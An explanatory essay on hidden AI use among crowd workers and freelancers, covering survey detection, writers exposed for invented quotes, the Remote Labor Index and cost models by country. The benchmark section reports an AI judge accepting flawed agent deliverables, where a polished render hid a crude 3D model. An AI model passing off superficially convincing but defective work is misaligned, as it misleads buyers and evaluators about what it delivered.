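On Mechanical Turk, 19 workers (38.8 percent) said they had used AI. The rules flagged another 22 (45 percent) who did not admit it. On Prolific, nobody admitted using AI.

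The method can wrongly flag people who write their answers in another program and paste them in. It misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answers, or who shows the chatbot a screenshot and pastes in its answers to only a few questions. It also counts people who only asked a chatbot to correct their grammar. Xu and Malkin could not find out what any participant had actually done. In addition, 40.8 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers had closely related internet addresses, while none of those on Prolific did. Some of these workers may have been the same few people running several accounts, in which case 83.7 percent describes accounts better than workers. Nationality does not explain the gap, since both groups were based in the United States.

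The flagged participants also did worse on a simple reading check, which 67.4 percent of them passed, compared with 90.9 percent of the others. They do not seem to have saved any time. These comparisons mostly reflect differences between the two sites, because 41 of the 46 people flagged in the main part of the study came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. Mechanical Turk had problems with careless answers long before ChatGPT.

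Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent AI use. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use it, their rules flagged nobody, though a fall from four people to none could easily be luck. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copy and paste. They estimate that at least 27.5 percent of that group still used AI, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Some workers seem to have given useless answers because they could not paste.

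Other researchers have found rates between those two extremes. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 34 percent of participants said they had used a language model. Stafford and colleagues looked for suspicious similarities between texts and estimated that roughly 21 percent of participants in their focus groups might have used one. Rilla and colleagues saw up to 45 percent of participants copy or paste text, but people do that for many reasons, so their figure is an upper limit.

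Buyers often fail to notice undisclosed AI use. Only 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written answers had seen any that they thought came from AI, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, who may be better at spotting AI text or may simply have run more studies. The most common clue was a writing style that sounded like AI, which is weak evidence. Only nine researchers had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool.

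Freelancers have more to lose than survey-takers because they are rated, and buyers usually read what they paid for. Both should discourage hidden AI use. But freelance jobs also pay more and take longer, so freelancers gain more from using AI on each one. AI use of some kind is clearly common, judging by Upwork's survey and Hasan's interviews in Bangladesh, but neither source covers what buyers believed, so they can't be used to estimate undisclosed use.

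### AI entries in design contests

On 99designs, a site for freelance designers, a client can hold a contest with an open call and choose a favourite from the entries. Rafael Rodríguez Deustúa, an illustrator in Guadalajara, Mexico, told Rest of World in 2023 that he had begun to see entries made with image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E. Deustúa does not use AI, and it bothered him that someone could win with an illustration they "didn't really do".

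Contests are unusually exposed to AI because only the winner gets paid. If a contest pays $300 and attracts 50 equally good entries, each entry is worth $6 on average. A designer who draws for five hours earns $1.20 an hour, while one who generates an image in ten minutes earns $36 an hour and can enter many more contests. As entries multiply, each one's chance of winning falls, and entering stops being worthwhile first for people who draw by hand.

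Deustúa is a competitor with a stake in the matter, and the account establishes only that AI entries were common enough by mid-2023 for a working illustrator to notice them. It does not show how many entries came from AI, whether any won, or whether the clients would have minded.

### Writers who seemed to be invented

The best-documented deceptions involve magazines that bought articles directly from writers. In August 2025, Jacob Furedi, editor of the small publication Dispatch, received a pitch from a "Margaux Blanchard" about Gravemont, a nonexistent town in Colorado. The pitch described it as a former mining town where investigators trained on human remains. Furedi could find no trace of the town and asked to see the public records requests that the writer mentioned. The writer replied but did not address this.

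Furedi alerted Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists. Its article *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) traced Blanchard's byline to at least six publications. Most of the pieces included quotes from named people whom Tobitt could not find. Wired had already withdrawn a feature about couples who married inside video games, and Business Insider took down two personal essays within hours of her questions. The other four, Index on Censorship, Cone, SFGate and Naked Politics, later removed their articles or said they would. Naked Politics had paid £75 for one article.

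Wired became suspicious of an article when its writer could not supply enough information to be entered in the payments system and insisted on PayPal or a check. An editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both judged it likely to be human work, according to Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. But after looking more closely at the details and at further messages from the writer, Wired concluded that AI had fabricated the story. It also admitted that the article had never gone through a proper fact check.

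That conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for AI use is circumstantial, since nobody has identified the writer or obtained an admission. The evidence of fabrication is much stronger, because Blanchard promised another editor to interview a person whom that editor had made up as an example.

A second case began with a pitch about private health care to The Local, a magazine in Toronto. Its editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, agreed to commission "Victoria Goldiee" before looking into her record. A doctor she claimed to have interviewed had never heard of her. Hune-Brown then contacted people quoted in her published articles, and several said they had never spoken to her. Publications including The Guardian, Dwell and the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland removed her work.

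Many of the quotations were believable. Elaine Sutherland, a law professor, told Hune-Brown that she had not spoken to the writer but that the words were "the sort of thing I might say". The Scottish journal's editor said the quotations had raised no suspicion because they were what he would have expected those people to say. Contacting the people in an article usually exposes this kind of fabrication, which close reading does not.

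Hune-Brown's findings do not show that the writer invented everything. One actor's publicist confirmed that an interview had taken place, and two earlier articles came down because they borrowed too much from other publications, which a writer can do without AI. When Hune-Brown brought up the quotations on a phone call, the writer hung up. He never established who or where she was.

The fees help explain why someone might try this, and these writers had no platform account to lose. Dwell's rates start at 50 cents a word. Hune-Brown remarks that this rate is hard to justify for a writer who really interviews ten leading designers, but good pay for typing a few words into ChatGPT.

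Some of the harm falls on honest beginners. After the investigation, Hune-Brown could not bring himself to search the remaining pitches for promising new writers. In May 2026, the Canadian news site The Tyee (2026) described another flurry of suspect pitches and a similar worry about editors whose job includes giving newcomers a chance.

### Whether AI work would pass inspection

Articles are among the easier work to fake because language models write fluently. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a much wider range of freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from real projects that 358 verified Upwork freelancers had completed. They kept 240 projects, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations, audio and web apps, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project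 took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

An AI agent, a model that can operate a computer by itself, receives the brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three trained evaluators compare this version with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

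*Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported in October 2025 that the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that an earlier figure of 16.1 percent covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the best rate today is probably higher.

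| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the rise comes from a better set-up. Agents now have up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent checks each result as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

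The last column of the table helps explain how bad AI work can get past a buyer. The researchers built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and tuned it until it matched their verdicts on older models. On GPT-5.5, it accepted nearly three times as many projects as the humans did, so about two-thirds of the work it accepted should have failed. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but the judge could not reliably operate the software.

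A buyer who cannot or does not open such a file is in a similar position. If a buyer does nothing, Upwork eventually approves fixed-price work by default. Buyers also lack the professional's version that evaluators use for comparison. Undisclosed AI work probably passes more often with ordinary buyers than the automation rate suggests, especially when the flaws are in parts they do not inspect. In another project, Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked convincing at first glance, but the prongs that hold the stone were not up to professional standard.

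How long a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Across the index, the agents' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. AI still could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but it finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. At the launch, the agents did best at sound effects, logos, advertising images, report writing and data retrieval. Their failures were often obvious, such as missing files, videos that stopped too early, or a house that changed shape from one view to the next.

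Delivering whatever the agent produces would be a poor business even if the freelancer never got caught. The test capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If it succeeded on 15.8 percent of $200 jobs and buyers paid only for those, the average income would be about $32 a job, and an average model bill of $40 would exceed it. A cheaper model or a careless buyer would improve the return, but a skilled freelancer who repairs the AI's work gains far more. Such repair may be the most common form of AI use on the platforms, but the index does not measure it because its agents work without human help.

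The index also leaves out jobs that involve dealing directly with a client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained. In a real job, the buyer may change the brief halfway through or ask why the designer chose a certain layout. A freelancer who did not do the work will find such questions harder to answer, though an AI assistant can help with them.

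### What disclosure costs the freelancer

Freelancers have a reason to keep quiet about using AI even when the work is good. According to Rajpal, *The AI Penalty* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that people pay less for AI-assisted work than for work of the same quality made without AI. Researchers can measure this penalty by showing people identical work and varying only what they are told about how it was made. Rajpal does not give the size of the penalty, but attributes it to people thinking that AI-assisted work takes less effort and depends less on the worker's own decisions.

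Market prices also suggest a discount, but they do not isolate the effect of disclosure. Translators earn less for correcting a machine's draft, known as post-editing, than for translating from scratch. Part of that difference may be fair, since the machine has done some of the work. Rajpal argues that it is often too large, because correcting a text that reads well but is wrong can take more care than writing a new one. Freelancers Rajpal interviewed said that clients likewise pay them less to check and fix AI output than they once paid for original work.

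Disclosing AI use does not always lower the price. Santiago Bautista González, an illustrator in Guadalajara, lost a third of his Fiverr income in January 2023 and began to offer AI illustrations openly, at the same base price as his hand-drawn ones. He made a sale on the first day, and the added exposure also brought him more orders for hand-drawn work. But he was only one seller, AI images were a novelty at the time, and his buyers were looking for them. A buyer who learns that an expected drawing came from Midjourney may react differently.

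Any penalty for using AI falls on freelancers who disclose it, while those who don't keep the full fee unless the buyer finds out. That advantage shrinks when buyers cut their offers to everyone because AI could do the work, a tactic one of Hasan's interviewees described. Freelancers who use no AI also lose in that case, because they get the lower price without saving time.

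## How income gaps change the gain and the risk of hiding AI use

A freelancer who hides AI use keeps the full fee, but can lose both the fee and the account if the buyer finds out. For established freelancers, low local wages should weaken the motive to hide it, even though $200 buys more in Dhaka than in Denver. The hours that AI saves them are worth few dollars, and a good account is hard to replace with local work. Low wages should strengthen the motive of newcomers who could not do the job without AI. These are predictions, as no study has compared hidden AI use among freelancers in different countries. Research on scientific papers and computer code suggests that language and the type of work matter at least as much as income.

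### Time saved and accounts lost

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A job pays w dollars. By hand it takes h hours, and the freelancer could earn v dollars an hour elsewhere, which is the outside wage. With AI the job takes only k hours, plus a dollars for the tool. The buyer discovers hidden AI use with probability p, and the freelancer then loses the fee and the account value R. After subtracting the value of their time, freelancers who work by hand keep

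w − vh

and those who hide AI use keep, on average,

w − vk − a − p(w + R)

Hiding therefore beats handwork when

v(h − k) − a > p(w + R)

The left side is the value of the time saved minus the cost of the tool. The right side is the expected loss from getting caught.

Suppose a job pays $200 and takes ten hours by hand or two with AI. The tool costs $5, buyers discover hidden AI use in one case in ten, and a freelancer who is caught loses both the payment and an account worth $1,000. The expected loss is then 0.1 × $1,200, or $120. For a freelancer with an outside wage of $40, the eight hours saved are worth $320, or $315 after paying for the tool, so hiding AI use is better than working by hand. With an outside wage of $4, the gain is only $27, which is less than the expected loss. The gain equals the expected loss at an outside wage of about $15.60. If freelancers differ only in the value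 of the time they save, those with higher outside wages therefore have more reason to hide AI use.

The $315 needs some care, because someone who can earn $40 an hour elsewhere would not spend ten hours on a $200 job. This freelancer would be $5 worse off taking the job and hiding AI use than turning it down. So AI may tempt high-wage freelancers mostly by making low-paying jobs worth taking again. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers from Upwork, Fiverr and three other platforms, and some felt they had to use AI to keep up. One feared losing jobs to "people charging half my rate overseas".

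The value of an account also varies by country, because it depends on how much more the freelancer can earn with it than without it. Brinatti and colleagues' data suggest that Americans earn about as much on a platform as off it, while an Indian freelancer may earn two to three times the outside wage. Suppose the American makes $40 an hour either way, and the Indian freelancer makes $13 on the platform and $5 elsewhere. If each account would have brought 500 more hours of work, losing it costs the American almost nothing and the Indian freelancer $4,000. For the Indian freelancer, hiding AI use on the $200 job would then save $35 but carry an expected loss of $420. This example understates the American's loss if finding equally good work takes months.

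The model also treats a dollar next year as equal to a dollar today. A freelancer who needs rent money this week may care much less about next year's earnings, which weakens the deterrent. Such pressure is probably more common where incomes are low.

### Newcomers who need AI to do the job

A newcomer has no ratings to lose, so R is close to zero. If this person also lacks the skill to do the job by hand, the alternative to AI is ordinary work at the outside wage. Hiding AI use on the same $200 job then brings an expected gain of

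w − vk − a − pw

With an outside wage of $4, that is 200 − 8 − 5 − 20, or $167. With an outside wage of $40, it is 200 − 80 − 5 − 20, or $95. The gap is much wider in working time, since $167 equals 42 hours at the lower wage and $95 equals 2.4 hours at the higher one.

The risk of losing a new account only slightly reduces the low-wage newcomer's expected gain from hiding AI use. If replacing the account cost $271, the amount of the application fees in Ahmed and colleagues' simulation, the expected gain would fall to $140. It would disappear only if the account were worth about $1,670 or buyers discovered 94 percent of cases of hidden AI use.

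The calculation assumes that AI does the job well enough, which it often does not. Suppose buyers accept only one in four jobs done with AI and discover the AI in a tenth of those they accept. The average income is then $45 per attempt. A newcomer with an outside wage of $4 an hour still comes out $32 ahead, or eight hours' pay, while one with an outside wage of $40 an hour loses $40. Low-wage newcomers can therefore afford far more failed attempts, though many are never hired at all.

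The same newcomer gains nearly as much by telling the buyer about the AI as by hiding it, provided the buyer still pays a similar price.

### When disclosure is an option

Suppose a buyer who knows about the AI pays a fraction d less. The freelancer's hours and tool cost are the same whether or not the buyer knows, so they cancel out, and hiding beats disclosure when

dw > p(w + R)

The outside wage matters only through the account value R. If clients pay 30 percent less for disclosed AI work, hiding AI use gains $60 on a $200 job. That is less than the $120 expected loss on an account worth $1,000, but more than the $20 expected loss on a new one. The gain equals the expected loss when the account is worth $400.

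The table shows how much of the $200 payment a freelancer has left after subtracting the cost of the tool, the expected loss from getting caught, and the hours worked, valued at the outside wage.

| Freelancer | By hand | Hidden AI | Disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside wage $40, account worth $1,000 | −$200 | −$5 | $55 |
| Outside wage $4, account worth $1,000 | $160 | $67 | $127 |
| Outside wage $40, new account | −$200 | $95 | $55 |
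| Outside wage $4, new account | $160 | $167 | $127 |

With an established account, the high-wage freelancer does best by disclosing AI use and the low-wage freelancer does best by doing the work by hand. With a new account, both do best by hiding AI use. However, a low-wage newcomer who can do the job by hand gains only $7 from hiding, so even a slight reluctance to deceive would outweigh the gain.

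The real values of d and p are uncertain. In surveys by Hwang and colleagues, 78 percent of 145 clients said they would permit AI use, while 66 percent of freelancers thought they were allowed to use it, a difference that could be due to chance. When a buyer does not mind AI use, d is zero and the freelancer has no reason to hide it. Some buyers do penalize known AI use, though, and earlier studies that Hwang and colleagues review suggest that people judge novices more harshly than established professionals for seeming to use AI. If so, newcomers face a larger discount for disclosing and have less to lose by hiding.

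Freelancers and clients also disagree about p. Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers thought clients could usually recognize AI work, but the clients rated their ability to do so at only 3.1 out of 5. Of the 41 freelancers interviewed, 39 percent disclosed AI use only if the client asked, 12 percent did so up front, and 7 percent would not do so at all. So many may say nothing because they assume the client already knows and therefore don't think of silence as hiding. None of the freelancers described a direct conflict with a client over AI, so the chance of punishment may be well below the one in ten in the example. At 3 percent, the expected loss on the $1,000 account falls to $36, and hiding pays better than disclosure even for an established freelancer, though handwork still pays better than both if the outside wage is $4.

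### Hidden AI use by country

Testing these predictions would require freelancers from several countries doing the same jobs on the same platform under the same instructions, with records of how they worked and what they could earn elsewhere. Nobody has published such a study. Hwang and colleagues report their participants' age, gender and ethnicity but not their country. Hasan interviewed only Bangladeshis and did not ask what they told buyers. Xu and Malkin recruited only people living in the United States, and note that a more global group might behave differently. They also found a gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk, so a study that recruited one country's workers mainly from one site could mistake a difference between sites for a difference between nationalities.

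The largest comparisons between countries come from scientific publishing. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1.19 million biomedical papers. They used 379 words, such as "these" and "potential", that became unusually common in scientific writing after ChatGPT's release. The word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, although the trend from 2018 to 2022 pointed to 33 percent. Suppose that authors who did not use AI kept to 33 percent, and that AI put the word in every abstract it touched. The share of AI-assisted abstracts, β, then satisfies

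0.50 = (1 − β) × 0.33 + β

which gives β = 0.25. AI does not always use the word, so the true share must be higher than 25 percent. The researchers combined many words to get closer to it.

In 2025, an estimated 85 percent of papers from South Korea showed signs of AI assistance, compared with 82 percent from China, 80 percent from Taiwan and 28 percent from the United Kingdom. South Korea and Taiwan are rich, so low income cannot explain their high rates. Language fits better, since the estimate was 37 percent for countries where English is the main language and 72 percent for all others. The comparison is imperfect because the estimates use the same list of words for every country, which probably makes some of them too low. They also count light editing as AI assistance.

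Liu, He and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with another method in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, which estimates the share of AI-written sentences in more than two million papers. Between 2021–22 and 2023–24, that share rose by 3.5 percentage points in papers from the Netherlands, which ranks first in the world for English as a second language, and by 10.2 points in papers from China, which ranks 91st. Across countries, the correlation between English proficiency and the increase was −0.65. The increase was also larger in papers whose senior authors had shorter careers and fewer publications, which resembles the prediction about newcomers. But these scientists were not at risk of losing a freelance account, and younger people may simply take up new tools faster.

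Language matters in the model because it changes how long writing without AI takes. Suppose two freelancers have the same outside wage of $10 an hour and an account worth $1,000. The fluent one writes a report in ten hours and would save $75 by using AI, which is less than the $120 risk. The other needs 20 hours to write it in English and would save $175, which exceeds the risk. A rich-country freelancer who writes in a second language may therefore have a stronger motive to use AI than a fluent one in a poorer country.

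Hardly any scientists disclose that they write with AI. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) found that only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, or about 0.1 percent, mentioned AI help with writing. Because disclosure is so rare, the countries with more undisclosed use are those with more use overall. Not all of this is deception, because most researchers accept that copy-editing needs no disclosure, according to *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025).

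The ranking differs for computer code, where fluent English matters less. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) trained software to recognize AI-written functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) and applied it to the public work of 160,097 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. At the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29 percent of the functions by developers in the United States, 23 to 24 percent in Germany and France, and 20 percent in India. The shares were lower in Russia and in China, which ranked near the top in AI-assisted papers.

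AI use is higher in the United States than in India, as the model predicts if saved time is the main motive. But the data cover only six countries, so many other differences could produce the same order, and AI companies block access in China and Russia. Most of these developers also had no reason to hide their AI use, because they were not selling the code to a buyer who expected handwork. American newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the most experienced developers, but only the experienced developers measurably increased their output. Newcomers may therefore be the most eager to use AI but not benefit the most.

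### Access to AI and what it costs

AI use is much lower in poor countries, so fewer people there have any AI use to hide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with under 10 percent in many lower-income economies. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) reports that low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, and that by late 2025, use was growing twice as fast in richer countries as in poorer ones.

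These national averages are a poor guide to AI use among freelancers, who already own computers and work online, often in English. Of the 30 Bangladeshis in Hasan's interviews, 21 (70 percent) used generative AI, and some paid for ChatGPT Plus, a subscription with access to better models. In Hwang and colleagues' study, 79 percent of freelancers used AI. Neither sample is representative, but these two rates are much closer together than the national figures.

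Daepp and Slaughter also examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot from 2024. People in poorer countries were more likely to use it mainly for schoolwork or paid work, and people in richer countries for leisure. Users in Asia and Africa wrote to it in English far more often than the number of English speakers there would suggest, because the chatbot handled many local languages poorly. This limitation is less of an obstacle for a freelancer who sells to American buyers. A freelancer with weak English has much to gain from AI help but may struggle to give the tool good instructions.

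The price of AI tools probably matters most to freelancers with little work. If a subscription costs $20 a month, a freelancer with four jobs a month pays $5 per job, as in the model. The average freelancer in Hui and colleagues' Upwork data started only one job every three months, which would raise the cost to $60 per job. For a freelancer with an outside wage of $4, saving eight hours is worth $32, which is less than the subscription costs. With an outside wage of $40, the time saved is worth $260 more than the subscription costs. Free versions remove most of this difference, though they may not be good enough for difficult work. No study has linked the price of AI tools in different countries to what freelancers disclose.

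Formal bans on access also have less effect than one might expect. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* reports that scientists in China and Russia used AI for writing more than those in many other countries, despite restrictions on ChatGPT there.

### Honesty experiments across countries

So far, the model leaves out the discomfort of deceiving someone. If that discomfort is worth m dollars to a freelancer, hiding beats handwork only when

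v(h − k) − a > p(w + R) + m

Two large experiments tested whether honesty varies between countries when the material incentives are the same.

Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, asked 2,568 students in 23 countries to roll a die twice in a cup, where nobody else could see it, and report the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, adjusted for local prices, and a 6 earned nothing. The average claim would be 2.5 units if everybody were honest and 5 if everybody claimed the maximum. The researchers could therefore estimate how much a group lied, though they could not tell whether any individual had.

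Students claimed an average of 3.17 units in countries with less corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, and 3.53 units in countries with more. Both groups lied a little, and many students apparently bent the rule by reporting the better of their two rolls, which would produce an average of 3.47. The proportion who claimed the maximum whatever they rolled averaged 16 percent and was unrelated to how common rule-breaking was in their country.

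The gap of 0.36 units is 7 percent of the most a student could win, and less than a quarter of the typical spread among students within each group, so a person's country is a poor guide to their honesty. The experiment sorted countries by rule-breaking, not by income, and cannot separate the effects of the two because they often go together. The students were also rolling dice in a laboratory and, unlike freelancers, had no clients or ratings to protect.

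In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 40 countries. Each was a transparent case holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address. Some contained no money and others the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers checked whether the staff emailed the owner.

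Staff reported between 14 and 76 percent of the wallets, depending on the country, and most of that variation remained after the researchers accounted for national income. Differences in email habits may explain some of it, because a wallet kept safely behind the counter counted as unreported if no one emailed about it.

Staff reported 51 percent of the wallets with money and 40 percent of the empty ones. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets with $94.15. Staff there reported 46 percent of the empty wallets, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with $94.15. A model with only gains and penalties predicts fewer reports as the sum rises. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet felt more like stealing the more money it held, so the discomfort m can grow along with the gain. If freelancers feel the same about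 undisclosed AI use, a $200 fee that equals 50 hours of local pay may tempt them less than the arithmetic suggests.

Hiding AI use may not feel the same as keeping a lost wallet, which is taking someone else's money, because using AI without mentioning it is often ambiguous. One freelancer in Hwang and colleagues' study compared it to using Microsoft Office. It is closer to the behavior of students in the dice experiment who reported the better of two rolls and could still think of themselves as honest. Students in rich and poor countries alike bent the rules this way.

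Cohn and colleagues also asked 299 people to predict the US results. The respondents expected staff to report 73 percent of the wallets without money but only 55 percent of those with $94.15. Buyers reason the same way when they assume that a freelancer in a poor country will cheat because the money means more there.

### Who falls under suspicion

Even if freelancers everywhere hid AI use equally often, buyers would see more cases from countries that supply more freelancers. In 2019, 28 percent of freelancers on Freelancer.com listed India as their country, according to *Making Talk Cheap*. If buyers made 1,000 hires in proportion to each country's share of freelancers, and one freelancer in ten hid AI use regardless of country, buyers would see 28 cases from India and only two from a country that supplies 2 percent of freelancers. Anyone who counted only those cases, and ignored the 252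 Indian freelancers who didn't hide AI use, would wrongly conclude that Indian freelancers hide it more often.

Uneven checking further distorts the numbers. If freelancers everywhere hide AI use at the same rate, but buyers check half the work from low-wage countries and a tenth of the rest, they will find five times as many cases per hire in low-wage countries. Complaints, platform suspensions and news stories can all carry this bias, and none of them shows how many freelancers went unchecked.

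Language adds to the problem because few people can reliably recognize AI text. Xu and Malkin cite an experiment in which human readers did only slightly better than chance, and Holzwarth and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found AI detectors inaccurate. A buyer who cannot tell from the text may rely on other clues, such as grammar or the country on the profile. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by the survey researcher Leib Litman, who found that some respondents who looked like automated programs were people in other countries who knew little English. They were filling in surveys for money, and some may have cheated in other ways. Non-native writers can therefore attract suspicion both when their English is clumsy and when it suddenly becomes fluent.

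False suspicion also changes the incentive to be honest. Suppose buyers wrongly accuse a freelancer who works by hand with probability q, and the accusation costs the same fee and account. Hiding then beats handwork when

v(h − k) − a > (p − q)(w + R)

The fluent freelancer with an outside wage of $10 would save $75 by using AI. If buyers catch one hidden case in ten and never accuse anyone falsely, hiding AI use carries an expected loss of $120, so working by hand is the better choice. If buyers also falsely accuse one honest freelancer in 20, working by hand avoids only $60 of expected loss, which is less than the $75 saved by using AI, so hiding it becomes the better choice. Freelancers whose country or accent attracts more false accusations gain less from being honest, so buyers who act on a stereotype could cause some of the behaviour they expect.

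## False locations and rented accounts

Some workers hide where they live because buyers and platforms pay people from certain countries less or turn them away. Researchers and journalists know more about false locations than about undisclosed AI use because false locations leave traces such as internet addresses, payment records and sometimes court files. Bangladeshi freelancers describe posing as Americans to avoid low offers, and workers in Kenya rent accounts registered in Europe and Canada. The North Korean government runs the largest operation that investigators have documented, and it keeps most of what its workers earn.

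### Why a location is worth faking

Freelancers on Upwork set their own rates. Outlier, a site that pays people to write prompts for language models and grade the answers, sets the rates itself and lists location, expertise and the needs of the project as factors. According to *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of algorithms, Outlier pays what is customary in each worker's country. Two people with the same degree can therefore earn very different amounts for grading the same answers, and a worker who appears to live in the better-paid country gets the higher rate.

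Buyers also use location as a filter. For *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (2024), a study of errors in AI-written text, researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $9.30 an hour and accepted only those in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. They wanted native English speakers and used country as an easy substitute for a language test. The rule excluded fluent speakers in Lagos but allowed recent immigrants to Chicago with weak English to apply.

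The harm a false location does depends on the job. Someone in Nairobi can check a calculus problem as well as someone in Milan. In a survey of American voters, however, location is part of what the buyer is paying for, and answers from anywhere else are useless.

Location matters even where buyers see every applicant, as in Galdin and Silbert's finding that buyers on Freelancer.com preferred applicants from English-speaking countries.

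### Accounts for sale

AlgorithmWatch reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers followed advertisements in Facebook groups for accounts on Outlier and similar sites, and found two kinds of deal. In one, a worker buys an account registered in a richer country and keeps the pay. In the other, the registered owner lets someone else do the work and the two split the money.

The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain. In a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, they met a man with a Kenyan phone number who called himself Felix. He wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name and claimed to get ten such accounts a day. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo of Bartolome's identity document.

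Next the reporters tried to buy an account. Another member of the trade, "Rehan", offered one for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. After they paid, he asked for $30 more, and then for another $50. By then they had paid $100, and they never received an account. For a worker who earns $2 an hour, $100 is 50 hours' pay. They tried to buy only one account, so the share of offers that are scams is unknown. The seller has little reason to deliver, because a buyer can hardly complain to Outlier about an account that Outlier would have closed.

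For their second test, the reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and advertised for workers, offering them 40 percent of the account's earnings. Six people in Kenya talked to them. One said he worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him 50 percent, and another said he had worked on an Italian one until the project ended. Both sent screenshots. A third said he led a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters suggest that Kenyans are prominent in this trade because Remotasks, Outlier's sister site, hired many people there before closing its Kenyan business in March 2024. A man in India offered them his own Outlier account for only $25. Few people want Indian accounts because they pay so little.

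AlgorithmWatch describes the sellers as criminal networks. Some of the evidence supports this, since a member of the WhatsApp group also invited "Bartolome" to join a credit card fraud. But the reporters spoke to fewer than a dozen people, and account sharing is often more innocent. Family members may take turns on one account, and some delivery riders lend theirs to friends who lack work permits. The reporters also did not establish whether any of the workers used AI for the tasks. The Kenyan with the Canadian account said sites suspend people mainly for poor work.

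### What the worker keeps

If an account really pays $35 an hour, a worker on a 40 percent share gets $14 and one on a 50 percent share gets $17.50. The owner keeps the other $21 or $17.50 for being in the right location. This is the reselling form of wage arbitrage, except that the middleman supplies an identity rather than a client.

Whether the worker gains depends on what the same site would pay at home, and AlgorithmWatch does not give Outlier's rate for Kenya. Other figures are rough. RemoteStack, an unsigned blog and a weak source, puts Outlier's pay outside the United States at $5 to $25 an hour, depending on the country. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an Indian worker describes working about 15 hours for $20 to $30, or at most $2 an hour, before Outlier suspended the account and paid nothing. Kenyans who train AI for outsourcing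 firms earn from $1.50 an hour, according to CBS News, and a Kenyan worker quoted by Outsource Accelerator complained of getting $2 for a job that would pay $30 in the United States. A $14 share is seven times as much as $2.

However, the $35 figure is the claim of a man who later cheated his customer. A British doctoral student told AlgorithmWatch that he started on Outlier at $15 an hour. He did 12 hours of unpaid training on top of 36 hours of paid work, which cut his real rate to about $11. An American worker put the real rate at less than $5 after counting all unpaid time. The table applies the same two splits to these lower figures.

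| What the account earns per hour | Worker's part at 40% | Worker's part at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $35, the seller's claim | $14.00 | $17.50 |
| $15, a British worker's starting rate | $6.00 | $7.50 |
| $5, an American worker's upper estimate with unpaid time | $2.00 | $2.50 |

In the bottom row, the worker earns hardly more through the rented account than from outsourcing work in Nairobi, and has to trust a stranger to pass the money on.

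A worker who rents an account gains only if the gap in pay between the countries is wider than the owner's cut. On the large freelance platform that Brinatti and colleagues studied, Indians earned about a third as much as Americans. An Indian who took 40 percent of an American's pay would earn only a fifth more than under their own name, and the ratings would go to the account's owner. Renting pays far better on a site that sets rates by country and hardly uses public ratings, or for someone the site does not accept.

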